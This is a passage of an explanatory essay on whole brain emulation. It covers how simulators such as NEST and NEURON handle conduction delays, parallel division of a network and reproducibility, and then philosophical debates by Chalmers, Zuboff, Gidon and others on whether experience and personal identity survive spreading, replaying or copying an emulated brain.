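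This is good evidence that electric fields can shift spike timing, but much weaker evidence that memory or reasoning depends on those fields. Some theories hold that electric fields carry consciousness, which is a separate question from whether they alter spikes.

### Replacing distance with stored numbers

A model can reproduce the effects of distance without containing any distances. Let s_j(t) be the spikes of neuron j, w_ij the strength of its connection to neuron i, and d_ij the delay. The input to neuron i is then

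I_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij · s_j(t − d_ij)

Once the modellers have calculated the delays between neurons, they could delete every neuron's location and the model would produce the same spikes. NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons, can calculate delays from distances while it builds a network. It then rounds each delay to a whole number of time steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the rounding error is at most 0.05 milliseconds. A spike moving at 5 metres a second travels a quarter of a millimetre in that time.

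Modellers could store diffusion and field coupling as tables too, but the tables might be enormous. A human brain has about 4 × 10^14 synapses if each neuron has 5,000, whereas its 86 billion neurons form more than 7 × 10^21 ordered pairs. A program could ignore distant pairs, or calculate the field at points on a grid and look up the value at each neuron, but both methods require coordinates. Programs usually calculate fields after a run has finished, according to an abstract in *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS*2018)* (2018). Such programs leave out the fields' effect on the neurons.

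Stored delays also go out of date. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that delays along the long bundles keep shrinking until about the age of 30, by roughly 0.43 milliseconds a year between 20 and 30. If modellers scanned somebody at 20 and ran the emulation for ten simulated years with fixed delays, its signals would arrive about 4 milliseconds later than the original's at 30. Disease changes delays too. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* reports slower signals in patients with damaged myelin. If learning thickens the myelin around particular axons, fixed delays would prevent part of that learning.

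Growth is harder to handle because a new synapse can form only where an axon passes close to a dendrite, and a list of existing connections doesn't show which unconnected cells are close enough. A model in which synapses form and disappear therefore needs a map of the neurons' branches, or at least a list of possible partners for each neuron. The program can still use the stored numbers if it recalculates them whenever the anatomy changes.

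### Dividing the brain among processors

No single processor could run an emulated human brain, so engineers have to divide it among many. The simulator NEST numbers the neurons and assigns them in turn to "virtual processes", streams of work that can share one machine or run on several. With four virtual processes, neuron 7 goes to process 3, because 7 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 3. Neurons that touch in the brain may therefore run on machines in different rooms, and neurons from opposite ends of the brain may share a chip.

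The developers of NEST and NEURON, another widely used simulator, want results that don't depend on this division, but their promises differ. NEURON's documentation describes how to build a network that gives the same results on any number of processors, however the user distributes the cells. It treats comparing the divided model with the undivided one as an essential test, and any mismatch as a sign of an error. NEST's *Guide to parallel computing* promises the same results only if the number of virtual processes and their initial random seeds stay the same. Users can then spread those processes over one machine or several.

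The number of virtual processes matters because each one in NEST has its own stream of random numbers. If an engineer increases the number of processes from four to eight, neuron 7 moves to process 7 and draws different random numbers. If a person's emulation might run for decades on changing hardware, the engineers would have to choose a large number of processes at the start and keep it, or give each neuron its own stream instead.

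### Why the division can change the result

Even without randomness, the result of addition on a computer can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Near 100 million, this format can store only every eighth whole number, so −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost.

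An emulated neuron adds thousands of excitatory and inhibitory inputs. If the program adds them as they arrive from other machines, congestion in a cable can change their order and therefore their sum, because the computer rounds after each addition. The error is usually small, but it will sometimes determine whether a neuron reaches its threshold in one time step or the next. Rounding errors have stopped a researcher from reproducing the published results of a model with only 100 neurons.

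In a chaotic network, one changed spike can change all the activity that follows. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) ran a detailed model of 31,346 rat cortical neurons twice from the same state, with identical random events, but added a single extra spike to one run. The two runs diverged until they were nearly as different as runs whose random events varied. A tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect.

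Rounding would not necessarily harm an emulated person. With normal noise switched on, two runs from an identical state reached more than half their maximum difference within 20 milliseconds, so the brain's own randomness has a much faster effect than a rounding error. By Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, both runs are ways the original might have behaved. Sensory input can also bring the runs back together for a while. When Nolte and colleagues gave the model such input, neurons fired at times that were repeatable to within a millisecond.

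Exact agreement is still useful because it makes errors easy to find. If two runs that divide the brain differently across the machine should match to the last bit, a single lost message shows up immediately, whereas noise could mask the same fault for years if the runs only had to match on average.

### Fixing the order and the random numbers

The simplest way to fix the order is to sort each neuron's inputs by the sender's number before adding them. This takes extra memory and time, because the program has to hold all the inputs for a time step until the last one arrives. Another solution is to store currents as whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on order. With a unit of a thousandth of a picoampere, a 32-bit whole number can represent currents up to about 2 million picoamperes in either direction. But the designer has to choose the range and precision in advance. Sums outside the range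 overflow, and anything smaller than the unit is lost.

Simulated cells that share a stream of random numbers can affect each other even when nothing connects them. In an example from NEURON's documentation, two artificial cells fire at random and share one stream. When the start of cell 1 moves from 1 millisecond to 6, cell 0's second spike moves from 10.1 milliseconds to 17.3. Each cell takes whichever number comes next, so a change in one cell's timing changes which numbers the other gets. When each cell has its own stream, the same change does not affect cell 0's spike times.

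A designer can calculate each random number from the identity of the neuron, the identity of the synapse and the current time step. Any machine that calculates the number then gets the same result, whatever else it has computed. Using the time step also avoids a problem that Nolte and colleagues encountered. When each spike uses the next number in a sequence, one extra spike changes the outcomes of later spikes at that synapse. Random123, a software library that NEURON uses, generates numbers from inputs like these. Its developers report that it takes a few clock cycles per byte and little or no memory, so a four-byte number might take a dozen cycles.

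These remedies don't guarantee identical results on every computer. NEST's developers warn that results can also vary with the compiler, which translates the program for a machine, and with its standard library, because different versions calculate some random quantities differently. Engineers moving the emulation to new hardware would have to bring the same mathematical routines with it to keep the results identical.

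### When simulated time waits

Conduction delays make it easier to divide an emulated brain among processors. If a spike takes at least 1 simulated millisecond to reach any neuron on another processor, each processor can compute that whole millisecond before receiving spikes from the others. *Parallel network simulations with NEURON* (2006) describes this method, in which processors work independently for the shortest delay between them and then exchange spikes. In a test with 40,000 neurons on 2,000 processors, they spent 9.8 seconds computing and 1.3 seconds communicating.

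Suppose half of the brain runs in a data centre 10,000 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes 50 milliseconds. If the shortest delay between the halves in the simulated brain is 1 millisecond, each simulated millisecond takes at least 50 real ones. Eight hours of the emulated person's life would take nearly 17 days. The spikes would be the same, because neither half starts the next millisecond until it has all the messages from the other. The emulated person would notice nothing, as with any slowdown of a whole simulated world.

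The engineers could reduce the slowdown by dividing the brain where the connections are long. If the shortest delay across the division were 10 milliseconds, the halves could exchange spikes a tenth as often, and the emulation would run at up to a fifth of real speed. Including field coupling between the halves would remove this advantage, because electric fields act almost instantly and the halves would have to exchange data at every time step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the emulation would run at least 500 times slower than real time.

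### When the outside world won't wait

An emulated person who talks to biological people or controls a robot has to keep up with real time. At the Fudan University simulation's speed of 1/120 of real time, a half-second word would pass in about 4 milliseconds of simulated time. The program could record speech and play it back slowly, which would be enough for exchanging messages but not for catching a ball.

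If two halves of an emulated brain must exchange spikes every millisecond while running at biological speed, the fibre between them can't be longer than 200 kilometres, even if the computing takes no time.

Engineers who ignore the limit might let the program continue without waiting for late messages. A spike with a conduction delay of 20 milliseconds would then arrive 30 milliseconds late over the 50-millisecond link, as if the axon were 15 centimetres longer. Dropping late spikes would be like cutting connections at random. In both cases, the choice of where to put a computer would have altered the emulated person's brain. It would be safer to use nearby machines, or to let the emulation run slower than real time and tell the person so.

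The distance between the computer running an emulated brain and its robot body matters even if the emulation is perfect. A distance of 10,000 kilometres delays the robot's response to an event by at least 100 milliseconds. The emulated person might experience this delay as a clumsy body, even though every emulated neuron is following the right rules.

### Tests for a designer

Designers can test whether the arrangement of hardware affects the emulation by using a piece of brain small enough for one machine. Every run would start from the same stored state, as in the test of simulated position, but the runs would use one, two, four and a hundred machines. Designers should also shuffle the neurons among the machines and delay messages at random. If simulated time waits for the delayed messages, as it should, every run will produce an identical list of spikes. NEST's guide includes a small version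 of this test, in which a chain of four neurons runs on one, two and four processes and a file comparison finds no difference.

A change of compiler or chip may make identical results impossible. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* distinguishes replication, which aims for results that match bit for bit, from reproduction in a different framework, which aims for statistically equal results. To test for the weaker standard, designers could run the emulation a hundred times on each machine, old and new, with different random seeds, and compare firing rates, the timing between neurons and performance on tasks the tissue had learned. Differences too large to be explained by chance would count against the new machine. Some runs must be long enough to reveal slow drifts in the synapses.

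An emulation could pass all these tests while leaving out relative position, so designers also need tests in which the result should change. They could add gradually larger random errors to the conduction delays and record when learned behaviour starts to fail. This would show how accurately a scan must measure the length and myelin of axons. For electric fields, they could repeat Rebollo's experiment in the model by cutting the synapses between two pieces of cortex and turning one piece over. If the model's rhythms don't respond as those in the living slices did, its field coupling is wrong.

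If an emulation must run in real time, the program should also record every spike that arrives late, and there should be none.

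## Whether experience depends on where the parts are

If an emulation produces identical spikes on one machine and on a hundred, the emulated person will talk and act the same on both. It doesn't follow that they will feel the same, or feel anything. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, qualia. Comparing spikes can't detect qualia, so philosophers have mostly used thought experiments to ask whether rearranging a brain's parts would change them.

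### Causal topology

David Chalmers gives the best-known case for thinking that it wouldn't. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, an essay he wrote in 1993, defines a system's causal topology as the pattern of interaction among its parts, whatever their material and whatever links them. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves causal topology. He lists these changes:

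- moving the system in space
- stretching, distorting, expanding or shrinking it
- replacing a small part with another that does the same job, such as a neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs
- replacing the links between parts with others that carry the same dependencies, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one
- any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction as it was

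Of these changes, local position invariance in physics covers only the first.

Most properties are not organizational invariants. A plane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If a surgeon replaced a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would no longer extract energy from food. Chalmers thinks most mental properties are organizational invariants, so long as they depend only on the brain. Knowledge also depends on the surroundings. An emulated person who knows there is a bakery around the corner would lose that knowledge if somebody moved them to a street without one, because the belief would be false.

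Chalmers defines causal topology precisely with a combinatorial-state automaton, which describes a system as a list of components, [S¹, S², S³, …], each with a finite number of possible values. A rule for each component gives its next value from the inputs and every component's current value. A physical system implements the automaton if its parts correspond to the components and each combination of states reliably causes the combination that the rules require. This is stricter than Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, which matches the state of the brain as a whole and doesn't require each neuron to correspond to a separate part of the computer.

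The words "reliably causes" exclude recordings. Suppose neuron B should fire one step after neuron A. In a running emulation, A's spike makes the program add current to B, and B would have stayed silent if A had. A program that replays the log of an earlier run instead marks each neuron as firing wherever the log contains a spike. It still marks B as firing one step after A, but it would do so even if somebody had silenced A, so it goes through the right sequence of states without following the rule.

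The same requirement is a reply to the philosopher John Searle's claim that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. A system with 1,000 components that can each take ten values has 10^1,000 possible states, and to implement it the wall would have to follow the system's rules from every one of them, not just pass through states that somebody can label.

### The fading-qualia argument

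Chalmers thinks that causal roles define beliefs, learning and perception, so any change that preserves causal topology preserves them. This is less obvious for qualia, because a feeling doesn't seem to be a causal role. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, therefore gives two further arguments. The fading-qualia argument is about whether a silicon version of a brain would be conscious at all:

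1. Suppose that a person is conscious, but that a robot with the same causal organization, made of silicon, is not.
2. A series of systems connects the two. In each, one more neuron has given way to a chip that does the same job, so all the systems behave alike.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, the replacement of a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like this.
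5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything it experiences.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot is probably conscious.

Chalmers calls the system in the middle Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise of the crowd, which he hears as a distant rumble. Some real patients are blind but insist that they can see. Their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as the original person.

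This argument also has to cover computers in which one processor handles many neurons in turn. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. The tiny people then take over one another's neurons, keeping written records of their neurons, until one person does all the work. If each step preserves the causal organization, the same reasoning applies, and the whole system is conscious. The remaining person doesn't have the system's experiences.

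### The dancing-qualia argument

Even if the robot is conscious, it might see blue where the person sees red. The dancing-qualia argument is meant to exclude this:

1. Suppose that a person sees red and that a silicon system with the same causal organization sees blue.
2. In the series between them, two systems must differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.
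3. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the corresponding neurons, with a switch to choose which of the two is active.
4. Flipping the switch would then change the person's experience, say from red to blue.
5. The switch leaves the causal organization as it was, so the person would not notice any change, however often somebody flipped it.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change, so the two systems probably have the same experiences.

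Both arguments are about replacing neurons, but they can be adapted to distance. Engineers could move the computation of an emulated brain to another data centre one neuron at a time, pausing simulated time until messages arrive. Chalmers says that the fading-qualia argument extends to systems of different shapes and sizes. He also points out that the parts of a living brain constantly change position while their functions stay the same. If experience depended on those positions, our own qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing.

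This is a good reason to doubt that experience depends on the exact position of every molecule, but a weaker reason to think that distance never matters, because the movements inside a skull are tiny and nobody has ever lived with their brain hemispheres far apart.

Chalmers also concedes that a surgeon couldn't swap a circuit for a much slower one and expect the brain to work normally. The experiment requires two versions that run at the same speed, so it can't show that slowing down the whole brain leaves its qualia unchanged. This matters for an emulation divided between distant data centres, which might run much slower than a brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could change qualia when nothing else could.

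### Objections to the qualia arguments

Searle accepts that experience might fade, but denies that the patient would be mistaken about it. As chips replaced more of his neurons, the patient might realize he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice say that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before and the chips are doing what the missing neurons did.

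The philosopher Ned Block disputes that Joe is healthy. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports that Block thinks Joe's introspection is failing completely, which would normally count as a malfunction. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he has the same causal organization as the original person. But this assumes that health depends only on causal organization, and someone who thinks silicon can't feel has no reason to accept that.

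Mogensen's own objection is that experience might neither fade nor suddenly disappear. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity, just as water has to be H₂O. Replacing neurons with chips doesn't change the pattern, so the experience never turns into a dimmer one. It only becomes less clear that the pattern is still brain activity, because there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain. On this view, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. So he doesn't see pale pink, and no single neuron's replacement definitely ends his experience.

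Many people find it hard to imagine that there could be no fact about whether somebody feels a headache, although some philosophers defend such borderline cases on other grounds. Mogensen also has to assume that conscious activity involves the whole brain, which some neuroscientists dispute. In a 2024 working paper of the same title, he concluded only that we should be less confident that silicon can be conscious, and his objection doesn't show that it can't be.

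The objection could be adapted to distance, though Mogensen doesn't do this. If experience requires a single brain, and there is no exact distance at which scattered neurons stop forming one, there might be no fact about whether a brain spread across a city has experiences.

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) criticizes the dancing-qualia argument. A program can represent every causal relation in a furnace without heating a house. Harnad thinks feeling may be like heat, a property of certain physical processes that a computation can describe but not produce. Anyone can check that a simulated furnace is cold, but only a simulated brain itself could know whether it feels anything. Chalmers stipulates that the system will say and do the same things either way, so the person's failure to complain when the switch flips isn't evidence that the experience stayed the same.

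Chalmers would agree about the furnace, since heating isn't an organizational invariant. He and Harnad disagree about what noticing is. Chalmers treats it as something a brain does, so someone whose brain activity is the same as before hasn't noticed anything, whereas Harnad thinks noticing itself feels like something, which a description of what the brain does could leave out. Harnad is right that the argument can't rule out a change that nobody could report. But if experience could disappear without affecting any thought, nobody could trust their impression that their experience had been steady for the last minute.

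Harnad also gives a reason to care about layout. He doubts that computation alone could do everything people do, and expects that any machine with those abilities would need internal processes that preserve spatial shape, perhaps even the shapes of molecules. This prediction is about behaviour, so an emulation would refute it by behaving like its original through a robot body while storing delays in a table instead of distances.

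### *The Story of a Brain*

Under Chalmers's thesis, the parts of a brain can move apart without changing experience, as long as they keep affecting each other in the same way. In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines scientists who take the idea much further, one plausible step at a time.

Zuboff and Chalmers use "topology" to mean different things. In Zuboff's story it means the spatial arrangement of the neurons, including which way each one faces. Chalmers means the pattern of cause and effect. If engineers scattered a brain's neurons at random but kept all their connections working, they would destroy its topology in Zuboff's sense but preserve it in Chalmers's.

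In the story, a young man's body is rotting, and his scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath. They use a machine to produce the patterns of firing that go with pleasant experiences. One night a drunk watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists plan to replace the broken links with wires, so that the halves no longer need to touch. A worried colleague called Cassander suggests that proximity might be essential to experience and not just the usual way of getting it. The others ask how the hemispheres could know that wires connected them.

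Then someone points out that signals would take longer to travel between the hemispheres, by wire or radio, and that the delay would garble the pattern. So the scientists give each hemisphere a cartridge that plays the signals it would have received from the other. This fixes the timing, but the hemispheres no longer affect each other. Cassander objects that the scientists have dropped causal connection as well as proximity, and gets much the same reply as before.

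The scientists now see no reason to run both halves at once, so one laboratory can play its half of an experience on Monday and another can play the other half on Tuesday. They also drop the requirement on relative position and stop keeping the hemispheres face to face.

Ten centuries later, billions of people across the galaxy each look after one neuron in its own bath. They have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, without thinking about why. When a neuron wears out, its keeper replaces it with another of the same type, so the identity of the neurons doesn't matter either. A keeper called Spoilar then realizes that one neuron could stand in for all the others of its type by firing repeatedly. If order doesn't matter after all, it need only fire once. Neurons of every type are already firing in everybody's head, so every possible experience must already be happening, and the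 project is pointless. Worse, if experiences happen so easily, Spoilar's own experiences are no evidence that brains and neurons exist, yet the whole theory rests on that evidence.

Something must have gone wrong, and Zuboff leaves open which of Cassander's conditions the scientists should have kept. Chalmers's thesis suggests an answer, since it permits the wires if the timing stays right but stops applying when the cartridges replace them. From then on, if a neuron in the left half had fired differently, nothing in the right half would have changed. The two arrangements would also behave differently if a visitor asked an unexpected question. The wired halves could work out an answer together, but the cartridges would keep playing signals prepared for a different conversation.

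Each hemisphere keeps its internal connections at this stage, so the thesis still applies to each half separately. Once every neuron has its own bath and cartridge, no connections remain for the thesis to apply to.

The scientists gave up causal connection only because they couldn't get rid of the delay. Engineers running an emulation don't face this choice, because they can pause simulated time until messages arrive. One half could even compute a simulated millisecond at noon and the other half compute the same millisecond at one o'clock, as long as both had the messages they needed first. Chalmers's case of the one tiny person who does all the work suggests that he would accept this, since that person also handles the neurons one after another.

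### Replaying a recorded brain

The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turned Zuboff's story into an imaginary experiment. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike of every neuron in her brain. The researchers then do three things:

1. They use electrodes to make each neuron repeat its recorded voltages, overriding any influence from other neurons. The participant presses the button again, because the replay also drives the neurons that move her finger.
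2. They use light to block all the synapses in her brain and replay the recording again. The spikes are the same, since the replay was already overriding the synapses.
3. They cut out her visual cortex, take it away from the rest of the brain, and replay the recording in both pieces. If this makes no difference, they can keep cutting until single neurons lie scattered around the world.

Researchers have already replayed neural activity on a tiny scale. They recorded a spike at a squid's giant synapse and played it back, and the next cell's response was almost indistinguishable from its original response.

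At each step, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the participant still experiences green. If spikes alone cause consciousness, the participant should experience green every time, because the spikes never change. Anyone who answers no has to identify what else consciousness needs. For example, someone might think that experience survives when the visual cortex is cut free but left in place, and ends when the surgeons move it away. That person must hold that distance matters, and would then have to explain whether an animal's consciousness depends on the size of its brain.

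Chalmers's thesis is that systems with the same causal organization have the same experiences. It stops applying at the first step, when the neurons no longer affect each other and the organization changes. The thesis doesn't settle whether the participant then loses consciousness.

Gidon and colleagues ask why a brain should differ from other organs. If somebody replayed a stomach's muscle contractions and secretions, it would still digest food, and a replayed heart would still pump blood. One answer is that digestion is something a stomach does to food, so the cause of the contractions doesn't matter. But if thinking consists of the effects neurons have on each other, replay removes those effects.

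Gidon and colleagues describe replay as a decisive way to find out whether consciousness requires neurons to be active, to affect each other, or both. It is hard to see how the experiment could decide this, because the participant presses the button whether or not she feels anything, and replayed spikes might leave the same memories in either case. Stimulating the visual cortex of blind people through electrodes seems to offer a better test, because the rest of the brain is not controlled and patients can report what they see. Gidon and colleagues suggest that if consciousness requires neurons to affect each other, stimulating too large an area could reduce a patient's vision instead of improving it. But if the stimulated neurons sent the rest of the brain exactly their normal signals, the patient would report normal vision whether or not consciousness has this requirement.

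Replay would be much easier with an emulation. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, a log of 86 billion neurons takes up about 11 terabytes per simulated second. Somebody could play back the log of an emulated person's headache, or rerun the emulation from the same stored state with the same inputs and random numbers. Both would produce the same list of spikes. In the rerun, each neuron's activity would help cause what followed, so by Chalmers's thesis the headache would hurt as much as it did the first time. The thesis gives no reason to think the playback would hurt at all.

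### Theories on which the hardware matters

Gidon and colleagues estimate that several leading theories of consciousness allow experience at all three steps. One is Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory that the firing of particular neurons causes consciousness. Another is global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain. A third explains it by higher-order processing, in which the brain represents its own mental states. Defenders of these theories might disagree. A global workspace theorist could reasonably say that broadcasting a signal means affecting the neurons that receive it, and no neuron affects another during a replay.

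Integrated information theory measures consciousness by all the ways a system's parts could affect each other, including ways that never occur. Replay overrides all these effects, so Gidon and colleagues conclude that the participant loses consciousness at the first step, before anyone blocks a synapse. The theory's supporters apply this measure to physical parts, which in a computer are transistors and wires rather than simulated neurons. Two computers could therefore run the same emulated brain with identical spikes and differ in consciousness because their circuits differ. Dividing an emulation among more machines changes which circuits can affect which others, though distance itself doesn't matter. Anyone who accepts this has to reject a step in Chalmers's arguments, perhaps by accepting that Joe could exist.

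Other theories associate consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. On these theories, the participant would stay conscious through the first two steps as long as the field stayed the same, but might not after surgeons moved her visual cortex. The field in Rebollo's slices of cortex faded sharply within a few millimetres, so even a small gap could make a large difference. A program that calculated the brain's field perfectly would reproduce its effects on spikes, but the computer's own field would be very different from a brain's. If the field itself is conscious, an emulation on ordinary chips would lack the original's experiences wherever its parts were.

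Searle argues that consciousness depends on the brain's particular causal powers, a view he calls biological naturalism. He doesn't specify which powers, so it is unclear at what point the participant would lose consciousness. Gidon and colleagues suggest that the relevant power might be the way a spike travels along an axon, which replay preserves. A computer has no axons, so on that version an emulation would not be conscious however its engineers arranged it.

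### Parts that don't stay in one place

Even someone who thinks only organization matters needs to say what counts as having it. With a convoluted enough interpretation, one can attribute a brain's organization to systems that hardly anyone would call conscious. Chalmers suggests requiring each component to correspond to a distinct physical region, though he allows that there may be alternatives.

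Ordinary computers may not meet this requirement. A neuron stays in roughly the same place and keeps mostly the same parts from one moment to the next. A computer assigns memory as the program needs it, so the numbers for one emulated neuron may soon move to different memory cells, while the old cells hold something else.

In one thought experiment, a machine takes in a frozen brain, calculates the state it would have reached a moment later, builds a new frozen brain in that state from different atoms, and takes the old one apart. If the machine keeps doing this to its own output, the series of brains goes through the same states as a living brain would, and each brain helps to determine the next. But no brain in the series ever does anything, and it is doubtful that the series would have a single stream of experience, or any experience at all.

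Living neurons also replace their matter all the time, as Zuboff's scientists point out. A defender of the requirement can reply that the replacement is gradual and each neuron keeps working throughout. Nobody has shown that gradual replacement matters for experience, but the possibility gives engineers a reason to care about where in memory each emulated neuron is stored. They could give each one its own permanent circuit without changing what the program computes.

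The same issue arises when engineers "move" an emulation to another building, because they usually copy the data to new chips and leave the old ones behind. On Chalmers's list, this counts as replacing every part at once, whereas carrying the computer across town would count as moving the system. Whether the emulated person survives the transfer is a question about identity. If only causal organization matters, the experiences should be the same on the new chips, but someone who thinks the hardware matters would need to know what the new chips are like.

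The table compares what each view permits without a loss or change of experience. "Spreading" means moving the parts apart while preserving their effects on one another and the timing of those effects. The last column mostly follows Gidon and colleagues, and many of the other entries are inferences from what each view treats as essential.

| View | Moving the whole system | Spreading the parts | Replacing neurons with chips | Replaying a recording |
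|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| Firing of particular neurons | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Global workspace and higher-order theories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless broadcasting requires real effects |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Yes, if the physical effects stay the same | Only if the chips physically affect each other as neurons do | No |
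| Electromagnetic-field theories | Yes | No, if the field changes | Only if the chips produce the same field | Yes, while the brain is whole |
| Biological naturalism | Yes | Unclear | Only if the chips have the brain's causal powers | Unclear |
| Organization plus stable parts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each neuron keeps its own hardware | Not covered |

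## Copies in different places and the identity of the person

Suppose engineers load one person's brain scan onto two computers, one in Iceland and one in Singapore, and run both with the same inputs and random numbers. If location does not affect a mind's character, the two emulations will think and feel alike. It is still unclear whether either is the original person, and whether they are one subject of experience or two.

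"The same" can mean the same in kind (qualitative identity) or one and the same thing (numerical identity). Two new copies of a novel are only qualitatively identical, because you can burn one and still read the other. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. So personal identity is not an organizational invariant, even if experience is.

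### Theories of personal identity

Philosophers disagree about what makes a later person the same as an earlier one.

- On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or living body does.
- On psychological theories, a person survives if a later person's memories and other mental states continue theirs and causally depend on them in the right way. Many versions add a non-branching clause, which says that only one later person may do so.
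- On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits.
- The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is a relation of psychological continuity, which he called R, and one person can have it to two later people.
- On the branching view, one person can continue as two or more people, and each of them is a genuine continuation.

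Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent thought the traveller would survive, and 31 percent thought the traveller would die. When a broader group of philosophers answered the same question in 2020, 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent chose death.

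### Four ways to copy Dave

In Chalmers's example, a scan that leaves Dave alive produces two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. The table shows how each theory applies to this case and three others if emulations are conscious.

| Theory | Scan destroys the brain | Original survives the scan | Chips gradually replace the brain | Two copies from one file, original dead |
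|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave | Dave dies, perhaps at no exact moment | Dave is dead |
| Psychological, non-branching | Dave is the copy | Dave is neither | Dave survives | Dave is neither |
| Closest continuer | Dave is the copy | Dave is BioDave | Dave survives | Dave is neither, if they tie |
| Parfit | What matters continues | It continues twice | It continues | It continues twice |
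| Branching | Dave continues as the copy | Dave continues as both | Dave continues | Dave continues as both |

When the original brain survives scanning, most people would say that BioDave, the biological original, is Dave and keeps his house and friends. Chalmers uses this judgment in an argument against destructive scanning. If DigiDave, the emulation, is not Dave when the original brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying that brain would make him Dave. A closest-continuer theorist can answer that DigiDave is the best candidate for being Dave once the original is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether a separate body, perhaps in another room, survived.

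Defenders of branching say instead that DigiDave was Dave's continuation all along. Critics object that Dave's stream of consciousness stays in his own brain and a new one starts in the computer. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation research, has published an article arguing that the stream branches rather than staying in Dave's brain. In practice the branching view differs little from Parfit's, and both raise the question of whether DigiDave owns half the house.

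A person seems to survive if their brain is replaced gradually. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. No single month seems to make him somebody else, so the person at the end should be Dave. If 1 percent seems too much, the steps can be smaller, down to single neurons, which ordinary people lose without dying. The surgeons could then do the same work in hours, or even seconds, until it hardly differs from replacing the whole brain at once.

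This contradicts the argument from the surviving original, so one of the two arguments must fail. A pessimist might say that survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually ceases to exist. Chalmers thinks a better reply is that the intermediate stages matter. If sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, it arguably remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. He is inclined to think that people survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it and considers gradual replacement the safest method.

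Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that if Dave is identical to each of two copies made from one file, the copies must be identical to each other. But they are two people, who could have a conversation, so Dave can't be both. Nothing favours one copy over the other, so he can't be either.

The non-branching clause avoids the contradiction, but Olson finds it arbitrary. It implies that Dave survives one upload but not two, even though the second has no effect on the first. A harmless scan would also kill him, because BioDave and DigiDave would both continue his psychology. By the same reasoning, if your brain were secretly scanned, you could cease to exist without anyone noticing.

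### Hayworth's argument

In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth argues that people reject uploading because they misunderstand what a self is. He distinguishes the "MEMself", a person's store of memories, skills and habits of perception, from the "POVself", their experience from moment to moment. The POVself holds little information, and most of it is not unique to one person. For example, Hayworth's experience when he is happy is more like a happy friend's experience than like his own when he is sad.

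People are also poor at noticing changes to the MEMself. Somebody hiking alone might have a stroke that destroys their ability to understand speech and not realize it until they get home and their family speaks to them. We feel that our whole history is present at every moment because we can recall any part of it quickly. Hayworth compares this to the illusion that we see sharply across our whole field of vision, which arises because we can move our eyes to any part of it within about 300 milliseconds.

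He concludes that anyone who wants to preserve what is unique about themselves should care about the MEMself. Uploading copies the MEMself, and running the copy produces a new POVself. He thinks the interruption doesn't matter, because patients survive having their circulation stopped at low body temperature.

The surgical evidence is weaker than Hayworth suggests. The patients wake with the brain they had before, so a biological theorist can accept all of this evidence. The uniqueness of the MEMself also does not show that a copy of it is the same person, since a fingerprint is unique to its owner too, and copying it does not copy the owner.

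Hayworth accepts that his view allows several copies of one person, and uses a thought experiment to show that our instincts about them are inconsistent. A researcher tells John that a machine will copy him exactly, and asks which of the two Johns to jab with a pin afterwards. John says it makes no difference. After the copying, the researcher tells John A that he will be jabbed in ten minutes, which frightens John A and relieves John B. Hayworth thinks these reactions are illogical because John A has no physical basis for identifying more with his own future than with John B's.

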